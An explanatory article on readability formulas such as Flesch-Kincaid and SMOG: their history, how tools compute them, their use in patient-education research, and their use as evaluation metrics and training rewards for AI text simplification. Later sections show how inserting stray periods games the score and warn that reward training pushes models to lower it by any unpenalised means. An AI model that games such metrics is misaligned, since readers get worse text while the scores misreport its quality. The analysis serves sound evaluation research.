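# Readability formulas as metrics and training rewards for AI text simplification and patient education

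## What readability formulas are and why simplification and medicine use them

A readability formula uses countable features of a text, chiefly the length of its sentences and words, to estimate how hard it is to read. Most formulas give the result as a US school grade. A score of 8 means the text should suit a person who reads as well as an average eighth-grader, aged 13 or 14. The formulas spread from schoolbooks to official paperwork. In *Why Readability Formulas Fail*, Bruce, Rubin and Starr (1981) described publishers who designed reading books around them, US states that would consider only books with suitable scores, and insurance policies, tax forms and jury instructions that had to meet similar criteria.

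Researchers now apply readability formulas to text that computers write. Developers of text simplification systems, which rewrite a text so that more people can understand it while keeping its meaning, use the formulas to score the output. Some developers also use the score as a reward when training a language model. Medical researchers use the formulas to judge whether patient education material is easy enough for the public, and have begun using them to grade chatbots' answers to patients.

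### The Flesch equations and their relatives

The best known of the formulas is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level (FKGL). It needs a count of the words, the sentences and the syllables in a text:

FKGL = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

An older relative, the Flesch Reading Ease (FRE), uses the same two averages with different weights. Its scale runs the other way, mostly between 0 and 100, with higher scores for easier texts:

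FRE = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Suppose a passage has 100 words, 5 sentences and 160 syllables, so it averages 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word. Its FKGL is 7.8 + 18.88 − 15.59 = 11.1, and its FRE is 206.835 − 20.3 − 135.36 = 51.2. Flesch, who invented the Reading Ease score, includes a table for converting scores to school grades in his handbook *How to Write Plain English*. Scores of 50 to 60 correspond to tenth to twelfth grade, so the two formulas give consistent results for this passage. Flesch set the minimum score for plain English at 60. His samples of *Time* magazine averaged 52, comics 92 and the *Harvard Law Review* 32. A standard car insurance policy scored 10, and the US tax code scored −6.

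Shortening the average sentence by one word lowers FKGL by 0.39 grade levels. Removing ten syllables per hundred words lowers it by 1.18, about as much as cutting three words from every sentence. Neither equation has a term for grammar, word order, or whether the text is true or explains its terms, so shuffling the words within each sentence would leave both scores unchanged.

Five other formulas appear often in research on simplification and on medical texts:

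| Formula | How it measures words | How it measures sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gunning Fog | Share of words with three or more syllables | Words per sentence |
| SMOG | Number of words with three or more syllables | Uses a fixed sample of 30 sentences |
| Coleman-Liau | Letters per 100 words | Sentences per 100 words |
| Automated Readability Index | Characters per word | Words per sentence |
| Dale-Chall | Share of words missing from a list of familiar words | Words per sentence |

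Several of these formulas use features that were easy to count with the tools of their day. Fog and SMOG count long words, which a person with a pencil can do faster than counting syllables. *Automated Readability Index* (Senter and Smith, 1967), a report for an Air Force laboratory, describes a formula of the same name that counts keystrokes, which a modified typewriter could tally while a typist copied the text. Dale-Chall is the only formula in the table that checks words against a vocabulary list, so it can treat a short, rare word as hard. The formulas can give quite different grades for the same text.

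### Flesch and the children's reading tests

Researchers set the weights in a readability formula by regression, a statistical method that finds the equation that best predicts one quantity from others. They start with passages whose difficulty is known from tests on readers, count the long words and long sentences, and find the weights that best predict the known difficulties. The equation can then estimate the difficulty of new texts. A formula's quality depends heavily on the original passages and the people who read them.

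Rudolf Flesch was an Austrian lawyer who fled the Nazis in 1938 and took a doctorate at Columbia University. According to Oxford University Press' *Reading, writing and readability* (2019), the formula in his 1943 dissertation was meant for adult reading material. It rewarded names and personal pronouns and penalised prefixes and suffixes. Flesch had tried the existing formulas, which relied on word lists, but they hadn't worked for him on adult texts.

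Flesch's difficulty data nevertheless came from children. *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* (Tanprasert and Kauchak, 2021) traces the formula to the McCall-Crabbs Standard Test Lessons in Reading, a set of 376 short passages for grades 3 to 7 with eight questions on each. Flesch fitted his equation to predict the grade of the children who answered at least 75 percent of a passage's questions correctly. Five years later, he published the Reading Ease score in *A new readability yardstick* (1948), which was based on the same lessons but used syllables instead of prefixes and suffixes. He later explained that syllables are easier to count and that the results are statistically about the same.

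The lessons were a weak basis for readability formulas. In 1969 the psycholinguist G. Harry McLaughlin telephoned William McCall, one of their two compilers, to find out where the published grades had come from. He reports in *SMOG Grading* (1969) that each child had taken about ten lessons and a separate reading test. For each lesson, the compilers averaged the reading grades of the children who got a given number of answers right, then fitted smooth curves to the averages and took the published grades from those curves. Thousands of children took part, but Bruce and colleagues object that the lessons were designed only as practice exercises, not as measures of comprehension or text difficulty.

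McLaughlin knew the problem but used the lessons anyway because he thought nothing better existed. He defined a text's SMOG grade as the one at which readers answered every question correctly, whereas earlier formulas had required only half or three-quarters of the answers to be correct. "Grade 8" therefore represents a different level of comprehension in SMOG than in Flesch's method. McLaughlin also reported that the simplified SMOG formula falls within one and a half grades of the correct grade in 68 percent of cases.

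### The Navy refit of 1975

The grade-level equation came about because US Navy training manuals were too hard for the people who had to learn from them. Most new recruits had recently finished high school, but estimates of the average reading ability of enlisted personnel ranged from ninth to tenth grade. In *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) set out to refit three existing formulas, including Flesch's, to Navy readers and text.

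They tested 569 people at four technical schools and kept the results of 531. Each person took the comprehension part of a standard reading test, which was used to assign a reading grade. Each then took a fill-in-the-blank test, called a cloze test, on nine of 18 passages from training manuals, on subjects such as welding, fog and when to salute. The passages averaged 170 words, and every fifth word was missing. Readers had to supply the exact word, and the scorers allowed only minor misspellings.

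A passage counted as ninth-grade material, for example, if at least half of the people who read at ninth-grade level filled in at least 35 percent of the blanks correctly. Earlier research had found that 35 to 40 percent on a cloze test corresponds to about 75 percent on multiple-choice questions. Regression on the 18 resulting grades produced the weights in FKGL. The equation comes from the 1975 report, though later papers sometimes credit it to Flesch alone. Flesch's own score needed a conversion table to become a grade.

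Kincaid and colleagues remark that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade level. Their results on the 18 passages are worse than that. FKGL falls within one grade of the measured difficulty for five passages, and its average miss is about 2.1 grades, although these are the very passages that the team used to set the weights. By the same figures, the equation accounts for about 56 percent of the variation in difficulty. Six of the passages show the range:

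| Subject of the passage | Reading grade that Navy readers needed | FKGL |
|---|---|---|
| The role of the Navyman | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| When to salute | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| Operating a globe valve | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Uniforms of the day | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| How fiber rope is made | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Preheating metal for welding | 16.1 | 16.7 |

A plausible cause of the big misses is that FKGL doesn't account for what a reader already knows. People in the Navy know when to salute, so they could fill in the blanks however long the sentences were. The rope passage has mostly short words, but many of them name particular ropes and ship's fittings.

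Familiarity also lowered the grades the equation as a whole produces. The older formulas put the 18 passages at about twelfth grade on average, while the Navy readers' results put them at 10.9, and the refitted formulas came out one to one and a half grades lower than the originals. Kincaid and colleagues had expected something like this because their readers knew the vocabulary of Navy manuals, and they described the new formulas as specifically for Navy use. Anyone who scores a diabetes leaflet with FKGL applies the same reduction to readers who may never have met the leaflet's vocabulary.

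Some military researchers had dropped sentence length and relied on word difficulty alone. In their Navy research, Kincaid and colleagues tested that choice on another version of Flesch's formula, which counts one-syllable words. That count alone explained 41.6 percent of the variation in difficulty, and adding sentence length raised the figure to 57.6 percent. They therefore kept sentence length in the formula, while acknowledging the drawback that a writer can simply cut sentences in two.

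### Formulas fitted to competent human prose

People wrote all the passages used to fit these formulas, and they wrote them to teach or inform. Tanprasert and Kauchak consider this the most important fact about FKGL's history for anyone scoring computer-generated text. The researchers who fitted the formulas could assume that the text was mostly free of errors, but a developer testing a simplification system can't make that assumption about its output.

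McLaughlin argued that long words tend to be precise, so readers need extra effort to get their full meaning, and that long sentences nearly always have a complex structure, which strains memory. In ordinary prose, these associations hold well enough for measures of word and sentence length to be useful, but they are only associations. A sentence can be short because its author had one simple thing to say or because a program put a period in the middle of a longer one, and the formula scores their length the same way.

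Bruce and colleagues made this a condition for using the formulas. They listed several assumptions behind the formulas, including that the "text is honestly written", meaning that its author was trying to communicate something and was not writing to satisfy the formula. Flesch's own advice is in some tension with that assumption. He told writers to test a draft, shorten its words and sentences, and continue until they had the score they wanted. One of his tips was to "sprinkle periods" over the text. But he was advising people who were revising their own prose, and he showed them how to turn a subordinate clause into a proper sentence beginning with *and* or *but*. A competent writer who follows the advice will usually notice when a cut has damaged the meaning, but an automatic system may have no check for such damage.

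### Why simplification research adopted the formulas

Simplification systems range from programs that swap hard words for easier ones to language models that rewrite whole passages. The most direct way to evaluate them is to have people rate each output, usually for fluency, simplicity, and how well it preserves the content. This is expensive, and it is too slow for a developer who wants to compare dozens of versions of a system in a week.

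BLEU and SARI score simplifications automatically. BLEU, which comes from machine translation research, measures how many word sequences in the output also occur in a simplification that a person wrote. SARI makes a similar comparison but also uses the original sentence to account for the words the system added, kept and deleted. Both need such references. In *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) point out that references are costly to collect and that many tasks need several for each input, because there are many good ways to say the same thing.

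Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level (FKGL) needs no reference simplifications. A program can compute it for any English text in a fraction of a second, the result looks meaningful to people outside the field, and Microsoft Word has long included it. Researchers proposed it as a measure for simplification around 2010, several years before SARI existed, and continued to use it after SARI appeared.

Researchers also came to use these formulas on plain language summaries, which are short accounts of technical documents for non-experts. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) found 18 relevant papers from 2013 to 2025 in the main archive of computational linguistics, and FKGL was their most common readability measure. Competitions reinforced the choice. BioLaySumm 2024, a contest in summarising biomedical papers for lay readers, had 53 participants and measured readability with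 FKGL, Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau.

### From score to reward

A score that needs no reference text is also convenient for training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a program assigns it a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. Suppose a language model writes two simplified versions of a paragraph, one with an FKGL of 11 and one with an FKGL of 7. If the reward is the negative of the FKGL, the second version gets the higher reward, and training makes text like it more likely. Over many thousands of such steps, the model's style shifts towards whatever increases the reward.

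Ito and colleagues note that measures requiring no reference texts are often used as rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known version of the method, takes its reward from a second model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. A readability formula is far easier to use because it needs neither human ratings nor a second model. A developer who reports FKGL to evaluate a system may never have tried to lower it, but training with FKGL as a reward pushes the model to lower it in any way that the rest of the reward doesn't penalize.

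### Medicine and the sixth-grade standard

In medicine, the score usually comes with a recommended threshold, commonly about the US sixth-grade level for patient materials. This is deliberately far below the schooling of most American adults, because people tend to read less well than their years of education suggest, as the Navy's high school graduates did.

Papers that apply the sixth-grade standard usually cite a manual on health literacy that the physician Barry Weiss wrote for the American Medical Association's foundation. Some papers cite the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, for a sixth-grade standard, and others cite it for an eighth-grade one. The NIH citations tend to lead to web pages of advice on writing health materials, which the agency can revise at any time, so a claim about what the NIH recommends is hard to check unless it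 names the document and the date. The choice of standard can change a study's main finding, since a leaflet that scores 7.5 meets the eighth-grade standard but not the sixth-grade one.

Meeting the sixth-grade standard on FKGL requires substantial rewriting. To lower its score from 11.1 to 6.0, the 100-word passage would need sentences of about seven words if its vocabulary stayed the same. If its sentences stayed at 20 words, it would need to go from 160 syllables to about 117, so at least 83 of its words would have one syllable. It would be more natural to combine 12-word sentences with about 143 syllables per 100 words. That syllable count is hard to reach in medical writing because *medication*, *diabetes* and *hypertension* have four syllables each, and leaflets on those subjects must repeat them. Kincaid and colleagues suspected that repeated technical terms in Navy manuals could similarly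 push the computed grade above the difficulty a trainee experiences.

The data behind FKGL are also thinnest at sixth grade. The Navy's reading tests were designed for grades 7 to 12, and only two of the 18 passages, those on the Navyman's role and on saluting, were readable at sixth-grade level. Both score above eighth grade on FKGL, so they would fail either version of the recommendation. The passage with the lowest FKGL, 6.6, was about uniforms, and understanding it required a reading level of nearly tenth grade.

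## Computing a score, and why tools and formulas disagree

Computing a readability score means cleaning the text, splitting it into sentences, counting the words, counting the syllables or letters, and entering the totals into a formula. Only the last step is arithmetic, and the first four involve choices that can change a text's score by several school grades.

### Cleaning the text and finding its sentences

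Text copied from a website or a chatbot contains headings, list items, links and citation numbers as well as prose. Chatbot answers often also contain markdown, symbols such as asterisks that the chat window displays as bold type or bullets. *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports*, from the US health research agency AHRQ, advises removing punctuation inside sentences and any text that isn't in full sentences, such as headings and bullet points.

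Medical researchers differ in what they remove from a text before scoring it. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models for ICI-related liver injury*, deleted bullets, numbering, links and citation markers from chatbot answers but kept the wording. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing varicose veins questions*, left bullets and web addresses in. "Removing bullet points" can mean deleting the symbols or deleting the items, which affect the score very differently.

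The difference comes mostly from the sentence count. The Government of Canada's *Readability formulas, programs and tools* explains that the formulas measure sentences from period to period, so a bulleted list scores as harder to read even though lists help readers. Some programs also end a sentence at a line break. Readability Formulas, a website with a popular calculator, warns that extra line breaks can change the sentence count.

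Periods inside a sentence cause the opposite error. A crude program will end a sentence at "Dr." or in the middle of "2.5 mg". If it splits a 20-word sentence in half, FKGL drops by 3.9 grades.

### One bulleted answer, four grades

Suppose a chatbot gives this answer to a question about high blood pressure:

> High blood pressure often has no symptoms, but it can damage your heart over time.
>
> You can lower it at home by:
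> - Eating less salt
> - Walking for thirty minutes each day
> - Drinking less alcohol
> - Losing weight if you need to
> - Taking your medication on time
>
> Ask your doctor which of these steps to try first.

The answer has 55 words and 74 syllables. It has only two periods, so a program that looks for periods finds two sentences, and the second runs from "You can lower it" to the end. A program that treats every line as a sentence finds eight. Adding a period after the last item is also defensible, as is following the AHRQ advice and removing the list along with the line that introduces it.

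| Treatment of the list | Words | Sentences | FKGL | SMOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only periods end sentences | 55 | 2 | 11.0 | 8.8 |
| Period added after the last item | 55 | 3 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| List and its introduction removed | 25 | 2 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Every line is a sentence | 55 | 8 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

By FKGL, the answer fails the sixth-grade standard under the first two treatments and passes easily under the others. Removing the list avoids having to decide where its sentences end, but it also removes most of the advice, including the two longest words. *Readability analysis of ChatGPT's responses on lung cancer* (Gencer, 2024) prints real answers as samples, and their numbered items also have no period at the end.

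Raising the sentence count from two to eight lowers SMOG by 2.9 grades and FKGL by 8.0. SMOG takes a square root, which dampens the effect of a wrong sentence count. *Online Plain Language Tool and Health Information Quality*, a trial of editing software for health texts, likewise describes SMOG as less sensitive to formatting than other formulas.

### Counting words and syllables

Programs differ in how they count words containing apostrophes or hyphens, and in whether they count stray symbols as words. *CANVAS* (2026), a study of AI-written descriptions of art, recomputed 150 FRE scores with the script that had produced them and reproduced 132 exactly. The other 18 differed by a median of 0.84 points and by as much as 6.72, all because of how the script handled apostrophes. A program that splits text at spaces may also count each bullet symbol as a word. In the blood pressure answer, five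 extra "words" without syllables would lower the line-by-line FKGL from 3.0 to 1.9. Web addresses and hashtags raise a similar problem, and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health advises finding out whether and how people read them.

Syllables are harder to count. *ALT* (2022), which describes readability software for Portuguese, notes that no algorithm counts them without error and that linguists don't fully agree on what a syllable is. Some programs count groups of vowels, some use hyphenation rules, and others use a dictionary. Abbreviations can also cause miscounts. A patient may read "mg" as "milligrams", which has three syllables, but a program that looks for vowels finds none.

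*Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) compared five free Python libraries on 70 passages with known counts or scores. Four of the five, including textstat, which Gencer used in a later version, overestimated the median FRE by more than 5 percent and underestimated the median FKGL by about 5 percent, making texts look easier than they were. The paper also found a bug in one library, which was supposed to count the words with three or more syllables but instead added up the syllables in those words.

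Scoring all the texts with one tool makes the procedure consistent, but another tool might still rank them differently. In the privacy study, most of the libraries produced substantially different rankings of 1,500 privacy policies by reading ease. This is a reason for caution about the argument, which researchers sometimes make, that a tool's errors matter little if it scores all the texts. Zhong and colleagues, for example, accept that their absolute scores depend on the calculator but consider their comparisons between chatbots valid.

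Drug names raise the score even when the program counts their syllables correctly. *Pembrolizumab*, a cancer drug, has five syllables. Using it instead of a one-syllable word once in 100 words adds 0.47 to FKGL, and doing so five times adds 2.4. *Tips for getting an accurate reading level score* recommends removing medical terms before scoring a handout. The resulting grade can show whether the rest of the text is plain, but it no longer describes the handout patients receive. The Python library scireadability makes a smaller change, letting users enter the correct syllable counts for technical words.

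Errors in arithmetic can also change a score. McLaughlin designed SMOG for a sample of 30 sentences, so a shorter text needs its count of long words scaled up. The formula printed in *Assessing the readability and quality of online information*, a study of web pages on a form of vertigo, adds 3 to the square root of the number of long words without scaling the count. Gencer's ChatGPT answers averaged 13 sentences. For an answer of that length with 39 long words, the unscaled formula would give grade 9.2 and the scaled one 13.0.

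### Automated scores against manual ones

Mac, Ayre and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Readability Scores for Written Health Information Across Formulas*, tested how much this matters for health information. They chose ten web pages through the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, two on each of five health topics. They scored each page with eight calculators, including Microsoft Word, once as copied and once after preparing the text, which included removing incomplete sentences and mid-sentence periods. For reference, they calculated SMOG, FKGL and the Automated Readability Index by hand from the prepared text.

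On the unedited pages, calculators applying the same formula to the same text differed by up to 12.9 grades. The largest gap was for a page on diabetes risk factors, which the Hemingway app scored at grade 7.0 and the Online Utility calculator at 19.9, both using the Automated Readability Index. The page's FKGL ranged from 9.9 to 20.4 before preparation and from 11.0 to 12.2 afterward, close to the manual score of 11.9. Unpunctuated list items probably caused the original gap, since removing incomplete sentences closed most of it.

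Across all ten pages, preparation reduced the largest disagreement to 2.1 grades for FKGL and the Automated Readability Index, although SMOG scores for one page on chronic lung disease still differed by 2.9. For half of the pages, preparation required the team to discard more than 20 percent of the text, so the more consistent grade described only part of what a patient would read.

Mac and colleagues concluded that most of the calculators agreed poorly with manual scoring. They rated Word's FKGL among the few good performers, but in their table it averaged 0.9 grades below the manual score on the prepared pages, and it was 1.9 below on the lung disease page. An error of that size could make a leaflet written above a sixth-grade level appear to meet that limit.

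The team left out SMOG scores from two calculators, WebFX and Readability Formula, because neither applied the formula correctly. Researchers still use WebFX for SMOG. *ChatGPT-5.4 in health education* (2026) did, but guarded against such errors by recalculating every score by hand from the published formulas.

### Different formulas on identical text

The formulas would disagree even if every tool counted perfectly. In Mac and colleagues' manual scores, SMOG is higher than FKGL on all ten pages, by 0.8 to 3.3 grades (2.0 on average). One reason is that SMOG predicts the grade needed for complete comprehension, while FKGL predicts the grade needed for partial comprehension.

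The choice of formula can decide whether any material passes. In *Readability, Reliability, and Quality Analysis of Internet-Based Patient Education Materials*, Alamleh, Mavedatnia and colleagues (2025) scored 31 web pages on Ménière's disease, a disorder of the inner ear. The pages averaged grade 9.0 by FKGL, 10.8 by Gunning Fog, 11.3 by SMOG and 11.6 by Coleman-Liau. Five pages met the sixth-grade standard by FKGL, and none did by the other three formulas.

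One page also met the team's FRE requirement of at least 80. FRE uses the same two counts as FKGL, but the usual cut-offs don't match. A page with 12-word sentences and an FKGL of exactly 6.0 has an FRE of about 73, which is seventh grade in the conversion table.

Sun and colleagues' results show a larger disagreement. They asked four chatbots 25 questions about liver injury caused by immunotherapy, a type of cancer treatment. The questions were mostly ones that a clinician would ask, so high grades are no surprise, but the formulas disagree even about which chatbot was easiest to read:

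| Chatbot | Median SMOG | Median FKGL | Median Coleman-Liau |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13.5 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| Copilot | 14.9 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Perplexity | 15.9 | 16.1 | 18.4 |
| Gemini | 16.9 | 16.8 | 19.5 |

ChatGPT's answers are the easiest of the four by SMOG and the hardest by Coleman-Liau because they combine very short sentences with very long words. FRE and FKGL both depend only on words per sentence and syllables per word, so we can estimate these two averages from the scores. ChatGPT's median FRE of −4.4 and FKGL of 15.9 imply roughly 8 words per sentence and 2.4 syllables per word, compared with about 17 and 2.2 for Gemini.

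SMOG depends on the number of long words per sentence, and an eight-word sentence has room for only a few. Coleman-Liau gives less weight to sentence length. Cutting the average sentence from 17 words to 8 lowers the Coleman-Liau score by about 2 grades, compared with 3.5 for FKGL. ChatGPT's longer words more than cancelled the Coleman-Liau reduction. An average of eight words is suspiciously low for specialist medical prose, so the program may have counted headings and list items as sentences. If it did, part of ChatGPT's advantage on SMOG comes from its layout.

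The choice of formula can even reverse a study's conclusion. Gencer applied nine formulas to the same 800 ChatGPT answers about lung cancer. The average grade was 12.6 by FKGL and 15.0 by the Automated Readability Index, but 5.9 by the Spache formula, which is meant for children's books. A researcher who reported only Spache could conclude that the answers meet the sixth-grade standard.

### Scoring text in other languages

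The weights in FRE and FKGL reflect English, where many common words have one syllable. German words are longer on average, so ordinary German would look very difficult on the English scale. The German version of FRE has different constants:

FRE (German) = 180 − (words ÷ sentences) − 58.5 × (syllables ÷ words)

Maywald, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Readability of Chatbot Responses in Prostate Cancer and Urological Care*, used it on 231 conversations between German patients and a chatbot. The average score was 43, which counts as difficult. The average word and sentence counts imply about 2.1 syllables per word, so the English equation would have scored the same text at about 14. They also used LIX, which adds the average sentence length to the percentage of words with more than six letters and so needs no syllable count.

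The formula needs different weights for other languages. The Turkish version in the Python library textacy multiplies sentence length by 2.61, compared with 1.015 in English. The library has a separate index for Arabic, based on characters, word length and sentence length.

Some researchers use the English formulas anyway. *Assessment of the Quality and Readability of Web-Based Arabic Health Information* scored pages about bad breath with an online calculator commonly used for English, because earlier studies of Arabic dental websites had done the same. Written Arabic usually omits short vowels, so a program that finds syllables by looking for English vowels can't count them reliably, and the grade it produces can't support a claim about how hard the pages are.

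### What a study must report

Wang, Miller and colleagues, in *Assessing readability formula differences with written health information materials*, pointed out that researchers have no uniform guideline for applying the formulas. Until they do, another researcher can reproduce a score only if the study provides:

- the text as scored, along with the original if the two differ
- the cleaning rules, including whether headings and list items stayed in and what ended a sentence
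- the name and version of the software, or the date of access for a website
- the formula as printed, with its constants and language version
- the raw counts of sentences, words, syllables, letters and long words

Most studies provide some of this. Gencer gives the library's version number and all 800 answers. Zhong and colleagues give the calculator's address and the date they used it. Sun and colleagues describe their cleaning in detail, but their main text doesn't name a calculator.

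The raw counts are the easiest to add and probably the most useful. *The Readability of Patient-Facing Information in Public Reporting System*, a 2026 study of the City of Helsinki's website, counted the characters, words, sentences, syllables and long words on each page. A reader can use such counts to recompute most of the common formulas and to spot an average sentence length, such as 8 or 40 words, that suggests a problem with the punctuation.

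## Scoring a simplification system, and how the score can be gamed

Researchers judge a simplification system by human ratings, automatic scores, or both. FKGL is one of the most common automatic scores, but a system can improve its FKGL without making its output more fluent, more faithful to the original, or easier to understand.

### Human ratings

Raters usually compare each original sentence with the system's version and score the new version for fluency, meaning and simplicity. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (Cardon and Doğruöz, 2025) describes five-point scales as typical. *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification* (Sulem, Abend and Rappoport, 2018) used ratings from 1 to 5 for grammaticality and meaning, and from −2 to +2 for simplicity, where a negative score means the rewrite is harder than the original. The raters in that study often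 disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.77 on meaning, 0.59 on simplicity and 0.42 on grammaticality.

Researchers have no settled method for rating whole documents. Some ask yes-or-no questions about the same three qualities, some ask about coherence, and some test whether people can answer questions about the text. All of these methods take a lot of work. *Context-Aware Document Simplification* (2023) had 990 outputs to evaluate in order to compare four systems with human-written simplifications.

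### What BLEU, SARI and FKGL compare

Suppose the original sentence is "The physician administered medication". A person simplifies it to "The doctor gave medicine", and a system produces "The doctor administered medicine".

BLEU starts with the share of the system's words that also appear in the reference (the person's version): three out of four here. It then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. Of the three two-word sequences in the system's version, only "the doctor" matches. Over a whole test set, the four shares (p₁ to p₄) are combined in one equation, where BP is a penalty for output that is too short:

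BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

SARI scores additions, kept words and deletions separately. In the example:

- The system added *doctor* and *medicine*, as the person did, but missed *gave*.
- It kept *the*, as the person did, but also *administered*, which the person dropped.
- It deleted *physician* and *medication*, as the person did.

For additions and kept words, SARI uses an F1 score, which combines the share of the system's choices that match the person's with the share of the person's choices that the system made. For deletions, it uses only the first share. The three results are 0.80, 0.67 and 1.00. SARI repeats the calculation for sequences of up to four words, then averages the results.

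FKGL uses only the system's version, so it can't register a change in meaning.

| Score | Uses the original | Uses a human reference | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | No | Yes | Higher |
| SARI | Yes | Yes | Higher |
| FKGL | No | No | Lower |

Researchers often use BLEU to measure whether the meaning is preserved and SARI to measure simplicity, although Cardon and Doğruöz consider it unclear how well either score does this. A simplification system can score well on BLEU by changing nothing. Sulem and colleagues had people split long sentences from a standard test set into shorter ones while preserving the meaning. With eight references per sentence, the unchanged originals scored 94.6 out of 100 on BLEU and the split versions scored 73.0. Human raters saw a much smaller difference, giving the split versions 4.70 out of 5 for meaning and 4.43 for grammaticality, compared with 5.00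 and 4.80 for the originals.

### The effect of a stray period

FKGL adds 0.39 grades for each word in the average sentence, so cutting sentences of L words in half lowers the grade by 0.39 × L ÷ 2. The 100-word passage from the first section has 20-word sentences and an FKGL of 11.1. Adding a period in the middle of each sentence lowers the grade by 3.9, to 7.2. Adding three periods to each sentence instead lowers it to 5.2, which meets the sixth-grade standard even though the words and their order haven't changed.

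The effect is also large when only some sentences change. If a share p of the sentences gets one extra period each, the number of sentences grows by a factor of 1 + p, and the grade falls by 0.39 × L × p ÷ (1 + p). Adding a single stray period to the passage lowers its grade from 11.1 to 9.8.

A text such as "Go. Stop. Eat." gets the lowest possible FKGL. It has one word per sentence and one syllable per word, so its score is 0.39 + 11.8 − 15.59 = −3.4. Its FRE is 121.2, the highest possible. Putting a period after every word in the 100-word passage would lower its FKGL only to 3.7, because its words average more than one syllable.

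### Tanprasert and Kauchak's experiment

Tanprasert and Kauchak tested how much such tricks could improve the scores of real systems. They took the output of five systems on Newsela, a collection of news articles that people had simplified to several levels. PBMT-R adapted a machine translation method, and Hybrid added sentence splitting and deletion to it. EncDecA was a basic neural network, and Dress and Dress-Ls were neural networks trained with reinforcement learning.

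They then damaged the output in six ways. Each edit inserted a period or the word "the" at random, replaced a word with one of them, or did both. They applied each edit to 10 percent of the sentences, then 20 percent, and so on up to 100 percent. Because the choice of sentences and some of the edits were random, they repeated everything 100 times and averaged the results. These are the scores for Dress-Ls with every sentence edited:

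| Edit to each sentence | FKGL | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Insert a period at random | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
| Insert "the" at random | 5.19 | 0.199 | 0.362 |
| Replace the longest word with "the" | 3.62 | 0.205 | 0.362 |
| Replace a random word with a period | 1.44 | 0.198 | 0.360 |
| Replace a random word with "the" | 4.70 | 0.199 | 0.361 |
| Insert a period and replace the longest word | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

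The last edit could turn "The nurse explained how the medication lowers blood pressure" into "The nurse explained how. the the lowers blood pressure", reducing its FKGL from 7.6 to 1.9. Inserting "the" without removing anything raised the score instead, because the increase in sentence length outweighed the drop in syllables per word.

In the most worrying result, adding random periods to only 10 percent of the Dress-Ls sentences put that system first on all three scores. Dress-Ls already had the best BLEU and SARI of the five systems, but Hybrid had the best FKGL, at 4.78. The periods lowered the Dress-Ls FKGL from 5.02 to 4.54, while its BLEU fell from 0.237 to 0.233 and its SARI barely changed. The researchers found similar patterns for the other systems and on sentences from Wikipedia.

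The experiment's FKGL scores contain a small counting error. They match the published word and syllable counts only if the average sentence length is rounded down to a whole number. Without the rounding, Dress-Ls would start at 5.17 and Hybrid at 4.92. Adding random periods to 10 percent of Dress-Ls's sentences would still put it ahead of Hybrid, at 4.66.

### Why SARI barely changed

BLEU fell because a stray period breaks up word sequences that had matched the reference. Inserting a period into every Dress-Ls sentence reduced the share of matching single words by 6 percent, from 0.459 to 0.430, and the share of matching four-word sequences by 28 percent, from 0.138 to 0.100.

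Most of a SARI score comes from parts that a stray period hardly affects. For the unedited Dress-Ls output, the scores for deletions, kept words and additions averaged about 0.98, 0.07 and 0.03, so deletions supplied about 90 percent of the total. Inserting a period removes none of the original words that the system kept. It mainly lowers the scores for longer added sequences. The addition score for four-word sequences fell 18 percent, from 0.0189 to 0.0155, but it is only one of the twelve numbers that SARI averages.

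Inserting "the" at random raised SARI's addition score for single words from 0.038 to 0.052, because references often contain that word. Losses on longer sequences roughly cancelled the gain. Tanprasert and Kauchak designed their edits to manipulate FKGL, so they warn against concluding that SARI is hard to game.

### Predicting difficulty versus reducing it

FKGL is somewhat useful for comparing human-written texts. In *Readability-based Sentence Ranking for Evaluating Text Simplification*, Vajjala and Meurers (2016) tested it on about 81,000 pairs of sentences, each with one from Wikipedia and one from Simple English Wikipedia, which is for children and adults learning English. FKGL identified the simpler sentence in 72.3 percent of the pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model they trained on many features of vocabulary and grammar got 82.7 percent.

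They also used news articles that teaching experts had rewritten for English learners. One of the advanced sentences uses 18 words to describe mourners and admirers bringing flowers and candles to a shop in Beijing. The elementary version is "In Beijing, people went to the Apple Store with flowers and candles." The advanced sentence has an FKGL of 7.8 and the elementary one 5.8, so the formula correctly rates the elementary one as easier. But adding a period in the middle of the advanced sentence would lower its FKGL to 4.3, below that of the elementary version.

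The expert made several changes that help a learner, such as replacing "mourners and admirers" with "people", and these changes also shortened the sentence. Because writers tend to make such changes together, sentence length can predict difficulty even when it causes little of it. Similarly, shoe size predicts how well a child reads, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but wearing bigger shoes doesn't improve a child's reading.

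The 0.39 in FKGL came from comparing different passages, so it doesn't measure how much easier one passage will become if its sentences get shorter. Vajjala and Meurers, citing the readability researcher George Klare (1974), similarly say that changing the features a formula counts won't necessarily make a text more readable.

Some changes that lower FKGL also help readers. Sulem and colleagues cite two studies in which splitting sentences improved comprehension. But FKGL gives better scores to any system that splits often, whether or not the splits are sensible, and even if nobody designed the system to game the score. An early system from 2010 split 80 percent of its test sentences, and another from 2011 split 63 percent. Their developers were among the first to use FKGL for evaluation.

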